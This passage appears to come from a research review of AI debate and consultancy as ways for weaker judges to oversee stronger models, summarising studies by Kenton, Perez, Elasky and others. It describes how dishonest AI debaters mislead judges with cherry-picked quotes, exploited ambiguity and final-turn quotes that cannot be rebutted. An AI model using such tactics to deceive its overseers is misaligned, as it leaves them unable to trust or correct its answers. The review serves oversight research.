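| One debater shows two facts | The debater wins with any two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5 | 4 of 32 |
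| Both show one fact simultaneously | The second debater wins if their fact is next to the first debater's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 of 32 |
| One shows a fact, then the other replies | The second speaker wins only with certain replies to each fact | 3 of 32 |

With one speaker, a rule that accepted any two favourable facts would be wrong in ten states, because there are ten ways to have exactly two. Requiring both facts to come from the same group, either facts 1 to 3 or facts 4 and 5, cuts this to four. A debater with three favourable facts must have two in the same group, so they always win when they should. They win wrongly only if their only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

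When the debaters move simultaneously, the outcome is random in ten states, because each debater's best choice depends on a move they can't see. The judge is wrong half the time in these states, which counts as five mistakes.

The best sequential rule looks arbitrary:

| First speaker shows | Second speaker wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
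| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 2, 4 and 5 favour the first speaker, who should therefore win. The first speaker shows fact 4. The second speaker needs fact 2 or 5 to answer it but has neither, so the first speaker wins. The rule fails in three states. The first speaker wins when they should lose if they have only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4. They lose when they should win if they have facts 1, 3 and 5, because the second speaker can answer any of those three facts.

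### What a missing reply tells the judge

A judge who only counted the facts would learn almost nothing from this exchange. In 30 of the 32 states, each debater has at least one favourable fact to show, so the judge sees one fact for each side.

The sequential rule works because the judge also learns from what the second speaker fails to show. If the first speaker shows fact 2, only facts 3 and 5 can answer it. If the second speaker replies with fact 4, the judge can infer that facts 3 and 5 both favour the first speaker. Together with fact 2, they make a majority. The judge now knows four facts, although the debaters have shown only two. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model is sequential, and that the strength of a reply must depend on what it answers. Under the rule above, for example, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other, so whoever speaks first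 wins that exchange, although the two facts are equally important.

People seem to expect replies to match in this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students which city they would cite to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels. A debater who answers evidence from Bangkok with evidence from Brussels therefore seems to admit that the evidence from Manila would not have helped.

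Sequential turns aren't always better. Their advantage comes from a lookup table that no judge would invent while reading a debate, and under a rule simple enough to state in words, they can do worse. Suppose the second speaker must answer an Asian city with the other Asian city, and any other city with another one from outside Asia. This sequential debate is wrong in seven states, while a single speaker who must show two cities from the same group is wrong in only four.

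For AI debate, the model therefore supports a narrower rule that debaters must answer the specific evidence their opponent has just shown. In the bridge example, "no lorry should cross" contradicts the opponent's conclusion but doesn't explain the opponent's quote. A judge who knows that debaters are supposed to explain each other's quotes could notice this and infer that the debater has no explanation. But that inference is safe only if an honest debater would always give an explanation when one exists. A debater who missed the last sentence of the passage would look the same as one who had no answer.

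### Agents that could only choose sentences

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built AI agents that argued only by selecting sentences from a short text to show a judge. Each agent was assigned an answer to a multiple-choice question about the text. Some agents searched for the sentence that most raised a judge model's confidence in their answer, and others learned to predict which sentence that would be.

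In one example, the question was what two speakers were discussing. The options were computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each answer, an agent found a genuine sentence that made the judge model more than 99 percent confident in that answer, although only the last answer was correct.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether the sentences convinced people, using 100 questions from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. Five people answered each question for each assigned answer, after seeing one sentence. With the most persuasive agent, the results were:

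| Answer the agent defended | Chosen with no sentence | Chosen with the agent's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| A wrong one | 15.8% | 31.1% |

One true sentence therefore doubled the chance that someone would choose a particular wrong answer. The agents found it easier to support correct answers, but a judge who sees only one agent's sentence doesn't know whether that agent was supporting a correct answer.

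Perez and colleagues then let the agents for all the answers compete and showed people the combined selection. On average, people read 3.3 sentences out of 18.2. Their accuracy ranged from 65.7 to 73.2 percent across eight versions of the agents, compared with 82.3 percent for people who read the whole text. The best versions closed about 69 percent of the gap in accuracy between reading nothing and reading everything.

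The competing agents did not select better evidence than neutral readers did. When human annotators picked sentences that seemed relevant to the question, without defending any answer, accuracy was 73.5 percent. Choosing the sentences with wording most similar to the question gave 69.7 percent. Opposing agents seem to have cancelled out much of each other's bias, as one would expect from Milgrom and Roberts. But these texts were very short. A misleading selection would be harder to balance in a long story, because three sentences cover much less of it.

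### Judges who see both sides and still choose one

After the honest debater shows the missing passage, the judge still has to take it into account. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this step with language-model judges but no debaters. The judges checked claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. For 150 of these claims, the annotators had recorded conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judges received evidence on both sides and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient.

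Four models gave a one-sided verdict on 21.3 to 48.0 percent of these claims after Xu described the "conflicting" label in detail, told the models not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side, and gave them three worked examples. With a neutral description of the labels, the rates rose to 59.3–64.4 percent.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96 percent.

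The judges had often noticed the conflict, or at least could when asked. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers passed the study's validity checks said yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had given a one-sided verdict. Making the judges break the claim into parts before deciding reduced the errors for three of the four models. For the strongest judge, however, most of this improvement came with the opposite error of calling one-sided evidence conflicting.

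These percentages depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and Xu did not complete a planned independent check of those labels. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts at comparable rates when the evidence was insufficient, so the problem isn't specific to conflicting evidence. Most debate experiments make the judge choose a side anyway. An honest debater could also explain why one passage outweighs another, which nobody did here. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a language model will use a correction just because it appears in the transcript.

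### Reply rights and wider context

A right to reply is the most direct remedy, because nobody can repair the context of a quote before seeing it. It also has some theoretical support beyond the five-fact model. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares the ways a manager can consult the informed agents they depend on. It finds that hearing agents with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, is the only method that is efficient, resistant to collusion and minimal. Efficient here means that everyone gets the result they would have got if the manager had known all the facts.

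Replies between AI debaters have added little to judges' accuracy. A reply restores missing context only if the debater uses it to quote the omitted passage. If both debaters write their last statements simultaneously, either can save a misleading quote for the end, when the opponent can't answer it. A designer could prevent this by banning new quotes in the final turn, although the honest debater might then be unable to use a passage it found late.

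Software could also show the judge the sentences before and after every quote, without penalizing the debaters. In the bridge example, the sentence after the dishonest debater's quote is about drivers cheering, which makes the wrong answer look more plausible. But the sentences around the honest debater's quote include the engineer's explanation. With this added context, the two quotes would together show the judge the whole passage, which is 236 characters instead of 52. This works because the explanation comes right after one of the quotes. If it came a page later, the judge would have more to read and still wouldn't see it. Automatic context is most useful for problems close to the quote, such as a missing speaker or a condition earlier in the same sentence.

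### Separate quote budgets

The honest debater in the bridge example has to choose between adding context to the opponent's quote and presenting new evidence of its own. A separate allowance, usable only for text relevant to a quote the opponent has already shown, would remove this conflict.

If the 2023 human debates had given each debater another 150 characters in every round after the first, the judge would have had to read at most 510 extra characters in an average debate of 2.7 rounds (2 × 150 × 1.7), about 14 percent more than the usual 3,560. The dishonest debater could use the extra characters for more misleading extracts, so the rule would help most when the dishonest debater's quotes need more correction than the honest debater's.

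Penalizing debaters for each quote would be riskier than giving them a fixed allowance. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable facts lowers a party's payoff, each party may disclose less because others are also disclosing. The judge can then be worse off with more parties. A penalty on quotes could cause this, but a character limit doesn't have quite the same effect, since a debater gains nothing by leaving characters unused.

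### Penalties for omission

A debater with a quote limit must omit most of the story. A penalty for omissions would therefore have to apply only to those that change the answer, and someone would have to identify them.

Misinformation detectors already look for omissions in news. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) distinguishes eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons and missing consequences. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing fact. A similar tool with access to the hidden story could suggest passages for the judge to see. But to reliably identify which missing sentence changes the answer, the tool would have to solve most of the question itself. The judge would also have to trust it as a third source.

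The judge can also hold omissions against the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a speaker has several equally informative pieces of evidence but can show only one. The best rule puts them in a fixed order, and if the speaker shows the fourth, the judge assumes that the first three were unfavourable. This could work for a numbered list of clinical trials but not for a story, where most sentences are irrelevant to the question and the judge doesn't know what a debater has skipped.

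Penalties for omission can also hurt honest debaters, who sometimes miss a passage. A safer rule would penalise false claims about what the evidence shows. Glazer and Rubinstein find that their judge never makes a mistake if the first speaker can claim three favourable facts without proving them and the second wins by disproving any one. A speaker who has three such facts can list them safely, while one with fewer has to make a false claim, and the judge needs to see at most one proof.

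The rules of the bridge debate could similarly require each debater to say who wrote a quoted statement, when, and whether the writer later withdrew it. If the dishonest debater said that the engineer wrote hers on Monday and never withdrew it, the honest debater could refute this by quoting only the last sentence of the passage. The repair would take 61 characters instead of 127. The dishonest debater would also have made a false statement instead of just leaving something out, and the judge could hold that against them. The honest debater would still have to find the sentence, and the judge would still have to recognise that it refutes the claim.

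## Google DeepMind's comparison across tasks, turn orders and sides

Most of the experiments with language models hid a text from the judge, so debate may have helped only because the debaters could read that text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. They compared turn orders, numbers of rounds and answer positions, and checked what happens when a model defends the answer it would have given anyway.

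### Nine tasks and four judges

The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, or 1,152 in total. Every question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The experiments took about 5 million calls to language models, including those to write and judge the arguments.

| Family | Task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Long stories, mostly science fiction |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
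| Hidden text | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text |
| No hidden text | GPQA | The same kind of science questions, without the explanation |
| No hidden text | MMLU | School and college subjects |
| No hidden text | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
| No hidden text | PrOntoQA | Chains of logical reasoning |
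| No hidden text | GSM8KQA | Short programs that solve school mathematics problems |
| Images | MMMU | College-level questions that combine text and pictures |

For some tasks, Kenton and colleagues had to create the wrong answers. In PrOntoQA, they took a correct chain of reasoning and changed "is" to "is not" and vice versa in its statements. For each mathematics problem, a model wrote 32 programs, and the researchers picked one that gave the right result and one that didn't.

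Even with a hidden text, debaters could disagree about reasoning instead of evidence. One debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's explanation that the common bile duct begins where the cystic duct meets another duct. The honest debater argued that two ducts which join to form a third must be different from it. The dishonest debater argued that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same thing.

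The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the small open-weight model Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so in the image task the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

By default, a debate had three rounds of simultaneous turns, with up to 150 words per statement. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts of each statement and chose the most persuasive. The judge then read up to 900 words and named an answer without writing out its reasoning. It couldn't question the debaters, because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from questions.

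In consultancy, the judge questioned a single consultant over three rounds. Each question had two consultancies, one for each answer. Like each debater, the consultant could write up to 150 words per round, so the judge read at most 450 words of expert argument, half as much as in a debate. Earlier studies had doubled the consultant's limit.

Kenton and colleagues also measured how well each judge did with only the question and the two answers. For the hidden-text tasks, they added a condition in which the judge read the text.

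### Where debate failed to beat the judge alone

Kenton and colleagues present judge accuracy in charts and describe which protocols did better and whether the differences were statistically significant. To test a difference, they took two protocols' results on the same questions, randomly swapped results between the protocols 10,000 times, and counted how often the swaps produced a gap at least as large as the real one. They treated the difference as significant if this happened less than 5 percent of the time.

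Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both with and without a hidden text. The result for images is less clear, because the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix reports that its difference from debate did not have a low *p*-value.

Debate did less well against the judge alone:

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
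|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

When the judges couldn't see the text, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they read the text themselves, so the debaters passed on only part of the information in it.

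On tasks without a hidden text, debate significantly helped only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. Even this result is fragile, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the 5 percent cutoff by the number of tests. With four tests, the cutoff would be 1.25 percent, and GPT-3.5's result would no longer be significant.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to make much use of a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was a poor test of oversight because it was as strong as the debaters. They give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, where debate helped little or not at all.

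One possible reason is that training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates. Adding six worked examples to the prompt didn't significantly change judges' accuracy overall, and asking them to reason before deciding either made no difference or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that when weaker judges write out their own reasoning, they ignore the debaters' better reasoning. They suggest training judges on debates, which Arnesen and colleagues later did.

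### Mistakes when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. None of these debates had a hidden passage, and the mistakes were different from those in debates that did, where honest debaters often chose poor quotes.

In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. Poor debating by the honest debater caused only one mistake.

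In TruthfulQA, half of the mistakes involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. In two debates the honest debater argued badly, and in another two the judge overlooked part of the question. One mistake was a logical error, and one dispute could not be settled without a trustworthy outside source.

These debates are a small sample of one judge's failures, but they show that finding the flaw isn't always enough. A quote checker wouldn't have helped with the logic questions, because the judge had all the relevant statements and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

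In a separate test with single-round debates, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with four drafts. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on questions with a hidden text, but made little difference on questions without one, where the debaters' ratings also varied less. All the debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill as it had in the study by Khan and colleagues.

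### Open consultancy and open debate

Two other protocols are closer to how an ordinary assistant behaves. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, does the same, and the other must defend the remaining answer.

Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations for these protocols. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, giving it the text if there was one, and selected the consultancies in which the consultant had defended the answer it gave. For open debate, they labelled the debater who had defended that answer as the protagonist. The judge didn't know which debater this was. The results show how judges respond to a model's own right and wrong answers, but not whether a model argues differently when it is free to choose.

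Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer for 88 percent of the hidden-text questions, 84 percent of those without a hidden text, and 71 percent of the image questions. A judge who always agreed with the consultant, even when it was wrong, would have the same accuracies.

In open consultancy, judges followed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they followed the debater's choice much less often when it was wrong, and slightly less often when it was right because the opponent sometimes talked them out of it.

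Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90 percent of both its right and wrong answers. In open debate, the judge accepts 85 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| Right answers rejected | 8.4 | 12.6 |
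| Wrong answers approved | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Judge accuracy | 77.2% | 77.8% |

The accuracies are almost the same, but judges approve a third fewer wrong answers in open debate. If their verdicts were used as a training signal, the model would receive less reward for its mistakes, but it would also lose reward for some correct answers.

On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. In the other two task families, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, while weaker judges did worse with open debate. The case for open debate therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

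Judges also caught fewer mistakes in open consultancy than when consultants had to defend an assigned wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is also more likely to get them wrong. With assigned answers, consultants often defend a wrong answer to an easy question. Experiments with assigned sides may therefore make judges look better at catching a model's real mistakes than they are.

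### Sequential and simultaneous turns

Kenton and colleagues used one draft per statement instead of four when they compared turn orders. With sequential turns, a debater called Alice wrote first in each round, and her opponent, Bob, read her statement before replying. Alice therefore couldn't rebut Bob's final argument.

Judge accuracy didn't differ significantly between sequential and simultaneous turns. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob's potential advantage was unimportant.

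Average accuracy is a poor test of whether the last word helps. Alice and Bob defended the correct answer equally often, so an advantage for Bob would help the honest debater in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half. If honest debaters won 80 percent of the time as Bob and 60 percent as Alice, their average would be 70 percent, the same as in simultaneous debates where they won 70 percent from either position. Irving and colleagues reported the honest player's wins separately for each order in the 2018 pixel game, which showed the advantage of moving second.

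The comparison therefore gives no sign that turn order changes judges' overall accuracy, but speaking last could still decide individual debates. Testing this would require comparing the honest debater's win rates as Alice and as Bob.

### One round or three

Cutting debate and consultancy from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy in either. In a debate with one simultaneous round, neither side sees what the other has written, so neither can rebut it. Accuracy therefore didn't measurably depend on rebuttals, although the single round also reduced the most a judge had to read from 900 words to 300.

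This makes the turn-order result less surprising, because if judges do equally well when nobody replies, the timing of the replies is unlikely to matter much. Both results might change if debaters were trained to use later rounds to attack their opponent's claims, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, or if judges were better at following an exchange.

In the round test, extra rounds gave consultancy judges more to read but didn't make them significantly more accurate. This suggests that having less to read wasn't the only reason judges did worse with consultancy than with debate.

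### Which answer comes first

Simultaneous turns give both debaters the same information, but the judge still reads one statement first. Alice always defended the first answer, and her statement always came before Bob's in the transcript. Judges often favoured one position, and this bias was stronger in debate than in the other protocols.

Khan and colleagues dealt with position bias by having the judge read each debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance. They therefore recommend putting the correct answer first or second at random, which avoids doubling the work.

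The studies' results differ partly because they set up their single-order tests differently. Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, so a judge that preferred first answers would look more accurate than it was. Kenton and colleagues randomised the position, so the same preference would raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. They also ran a new debate for the reversed order instead of reusing the transcript.

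Randomizing the order of the answers keeps the judge's position bias from distorting average accuracy, but a single verdict can still depend on which answer came first. This matters if a developer uses each verdict to reward a model.

### Differences too small to count

The charts show 95 percent confidence intervals. When the judge saw a question in both answer orders, Kenton and colleagues averaged the two results before calculating the intervals, because verdicts on the same question are not independent.

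The number of questions limits how small a difference the study could detect. With one verdict per question and accuracy near 75 percent, the intervals would be approximately:

| Family | Questions | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 640 | ±3.4 percentage points |
| Hidden text | 384 | ±4.3 percentage points |
| Images | 128 | ±7.5 percentage points |

Averaging two verdicts per question can narrow these intervals, and comparing protocols on the same questions makes smaller gaps detectable. Even so, a difference of a few points on the image task could easily be due to chance.

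The study doesn't show that debate helped Gemini Pro 1.0 on tasks without a hidden text, or that it changed accuracy on images. It also doesn't show a clear effect of turn order, the number of rounds (one or three), the number of drafts (one or four), or judging both answer orders instead of one. Some of these choices may have effects too small to detect with 128 questions per task.

### Turn order when agents try to agree

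Other researchers have studied turn order in systems where several models discuss a question, usually to reach a shared answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 151 such designs from 141 papers. Agents wrote simultaneously in 47.0 percent of the designs and sequentially in 42.4 percent, while 8.0 percent combined the two. They concluded that researchers had settled on the usual designs more by convention than by systematic comparison. They also warned that early statements can anchor later ones when agents speak in sequence.

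Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found strong order effects of this kind. They used 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those that commenters disagreed on most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed who was to blame until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

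In the synchronous version, two models gave their first verdicts independently, then read each other's and could change their minds in the next round. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 percent of the disputes it discussed with Claude and 0.6 percent of those it discussed with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent.

In the round-robin version, each model read the verdicts already given in that round. GPT-4.1 now tended to conform to earlier verdicts, as did Gemini, while Claude was less affected. GPT-4.1 may be hard to move once it has given an answer but easy to influence beforehand. If so, simultaneous openings preserve its independent judgement, which would be lost if it spoke second.

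This effect couldn't appear in the DeepMind debates, because each debater had to defend its assigned answer whatever its opponent wrote. It could appear if the second debater chose its answer after reading the first debater's. The moral disputes also had no correct answers and no weaker judge, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured revision and agreement rather than accuracy.

Zargari Marandi (2026) found little difference in a more tightly controlled comparison, *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*. Three language models discussed how news events might affect inflation. In one protocol, agents saw what others had written earlier in the current round, while in another they saw only the previous round. The prompts, models and settings stayed the same, and each protocol ran five times for each of 20 events.

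| Measure | Current round visible | Previous round visible | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that respond explicitly to another agent | 0.320 | 0.282 | 0.069 |
| Diversity of wording | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| Reduction in disagreement between forecasts | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.799 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first comes closest, but the measure is crude. A turn counted as a response if it named another agent and contained one of the words "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". This misses precise rebuttals that use none of these words and includes empty statements of agreement.

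The comparison also changed which rounds agents could see, as well as the timing of replies. Agents who could see the current round could not see the previous one. In an ordinary sequential debate, they would see both. Zargari Marandi didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate. Another model chose between two drafts of each statement, but it didn't have to decide which of two opposing agents was right. Like the study of moral disputes, this experiment measures how agents respond to each other and can't show whether a turn order helps a weaker judge find the truth.

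### What simultaneous turns gain and lose

With simultaneous turns, neither debater can respond to what the other writes in the same round, and neither alone gets the last word. A debater's chances therefore don't depend on who speaks first, although they may still depend on which statement the judge reads first. AI debaters can also write at the same time, which shortens the wait for a verdict.

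Simultaneous turns delay every rebuttal. If Alice makes a false claim in the first round, Bob can answer it immediately when turns are sequential. When turns are simultaneous, he has to wait until the second round, and Alice can't defend the claim until the third, when the debate may already be over.

Simultaneous turns also leave more statements unanswered. In a three-round debate, the last two of the six statements can't be answered if turns are simultaneous, compared with only Bob's last statement if they are sequential. A single round allows one reply with sequential turns and none with simultaneous turns.

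The better turn order depends on whether the judge uses the replies. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule requires sequential turns because the judge learns from what the second speaker fails to answer, but the judges in the DeepMind study did equally well without replies. For judges like these, a single simultaneous round is the better choice. For a judge who does learn from rebuttals, Michael and colleagues' format of simultaneous openings followed by sequential replies keeps the opening cases independent and lets the debaters answer each other sooner, but it gives one of them the last word.

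## Debaters who defend answers they hold

In most experiments so far, the experimenter chose which debater would defend the wrong answer. When an AI system in use gives a wrong answer, it does so because it believes the answer or has some reason to prefer it, and it may defend that answer differently from one it was told to defend.

### Why experimenters assign sides

Irving and colleagues worried that people playing the cat-or-dog game might both tell the truth because they were inclined to, so they recommended assigning sides at random, which guarantees that one player lies.

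Assigning debaters right and wrong answers equally often stops a judge from scoring well just by trusting the model, and it gives the experimenter more mistakes to study. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, 100 of its own answers contain 10 errors, while 100 evenly assigned answers contain 50.

### Why debaters might choose

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters in the eventual scheme to choose which answers they defend. No debater is then rewarded specifically for fooling the judge, so developers avoid training a model to deceive. Both debaters may defend the same answer, but a debater that expects its opponent to answer wrongly still gains by choosing a different one.

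Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that free choice can work even with a model that wants to mislead people, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose a judge would accept the best case for the correct answer 70 percent of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With a consultant whose side is assigned at random, the judge is right in

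0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55 percent of cases.

A consultant that knows these odds and can choose which answer to defend earns the most reward by always defending the correct one. After training, people can use the answer it picks, which will be right every time.

If the wrong answer is easier to defend, the same incentive lowers the judge's accuracy. With the two percentages swapped, assigned consultancy gives 45 percent accuracy, but a consultant who can choose always picks the wrong answer. One commenter on Roger's post saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing when nobody argues against it. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge would have to choose between them.

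Roger also points out that assigned sides discourage useful reasoning. A debater who must defend a particular answer has no reason to work through a long calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the calculation would support the other side. A consultant who can choose which answer to defend may do the calculation first and then defend the result.

Letting the consultant choose its side creates a problem if the judge also learns during training. A judge who finds that the consultant usually chooses correctly may start to accept every argument, and the consultant then earns full reward whatever it writes. Roger proposes that the judge score each argument as if the side had been assigned, without treating the choice itself as evidence.

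### A model that is right 90 percent of the time

Suppose a debate protocol scores 84 percent on evenly assigned sides, as the human debates of 2023 did. A developer now uses it to check a model that is right 90 percent of the time. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, 100 of the model's answers turn out as follows:

| | Accept everything | Follow the debate |
|---|---|---|
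| Right answers accepted | 90 | 75.6 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 14.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 1.6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 8.4 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |

Accepting every answer is more accurate, but it catches no mistakes. The debate catches 8.4 of the ten mistakes but also rejects 14.4 right answers. It is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (14.4 / 8.4). The debate can also be used to filter answers for a second check, rather than to reject them outright, because 63 percent of the 22.8 answers it rejects are right. If an expert could reliably check those 22.8 answers, overall accuracy would rise to 98.4 percent.

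A judge who knows the model's record and cares only about accuracy should overrule the model only on evidence that would take someone who thought both answers equally likely to more than 90 percent sure that the model is wrong. This is a high bar, since even the most confident judges in the 2023 human debates were overconfident.

The table probably overstates how well the debate works, because judges in Google DeepMind's experiments caught a model's own mistakes less often than wrong answers it was assigned to defend. If the judge caught only four of the ten mistakes, accepting a wrong answer would have to be 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one for the debate to be worth using.

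*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually right. In the first study, 192 participants answered questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could question the model freely. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage but made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

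### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge an answer that a stronger model has chosen for itself. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Neither can change position after that. The judge sees the problem and the solution and rules on whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

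The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Programs had to pass hidden tests, and puzzle solutions had to match a hidden grid exactly. The table below shows accuracies calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report, and adds a judge who accepts everything. The number of problems differs slightly between columns.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Accept everything | Judge sees answer only | Proposer defends answer | Debate with critic |
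|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

The Gemini and Claude judges worked on the puzzles and the other three on the programs. In every pairing, the judge with a critic did much better than one that accepted everything. But the last two judges did about as well without the critic.

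The critic raised macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues prefer, by 14.0 points for Gemini, 15.7 for Claude and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair. The changes for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were not statistically significant. In the three successful pairs, most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

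Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For a tree of three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the program didn't reject requests for three or four. The judge had approved the program when it saw no critique. After the critic pointed out this error, the judge confirmed it by working through a new example and rejected the program.

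The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1, and the critic pointed out that it failed on this input. The judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

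The gain also depends on the judge and its instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues kept the original instructions but used a judge as strong as the critic, the gain fell to 3.3 points because the stronger judge was better at spotting mistakes without help. Because they tested only five pairings, they describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

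### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two experts go further and adopt each other's answers. They asked pairs of language models difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections of expert-level problems. They kept the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two was right, then compared two formats:

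- **Debate.** Each expert defends its own first answer for five rounds and can't change it.
- **Joint discussion.** Each expert lists the points on which the two disagree, decides who has the stronger argument on each, and keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

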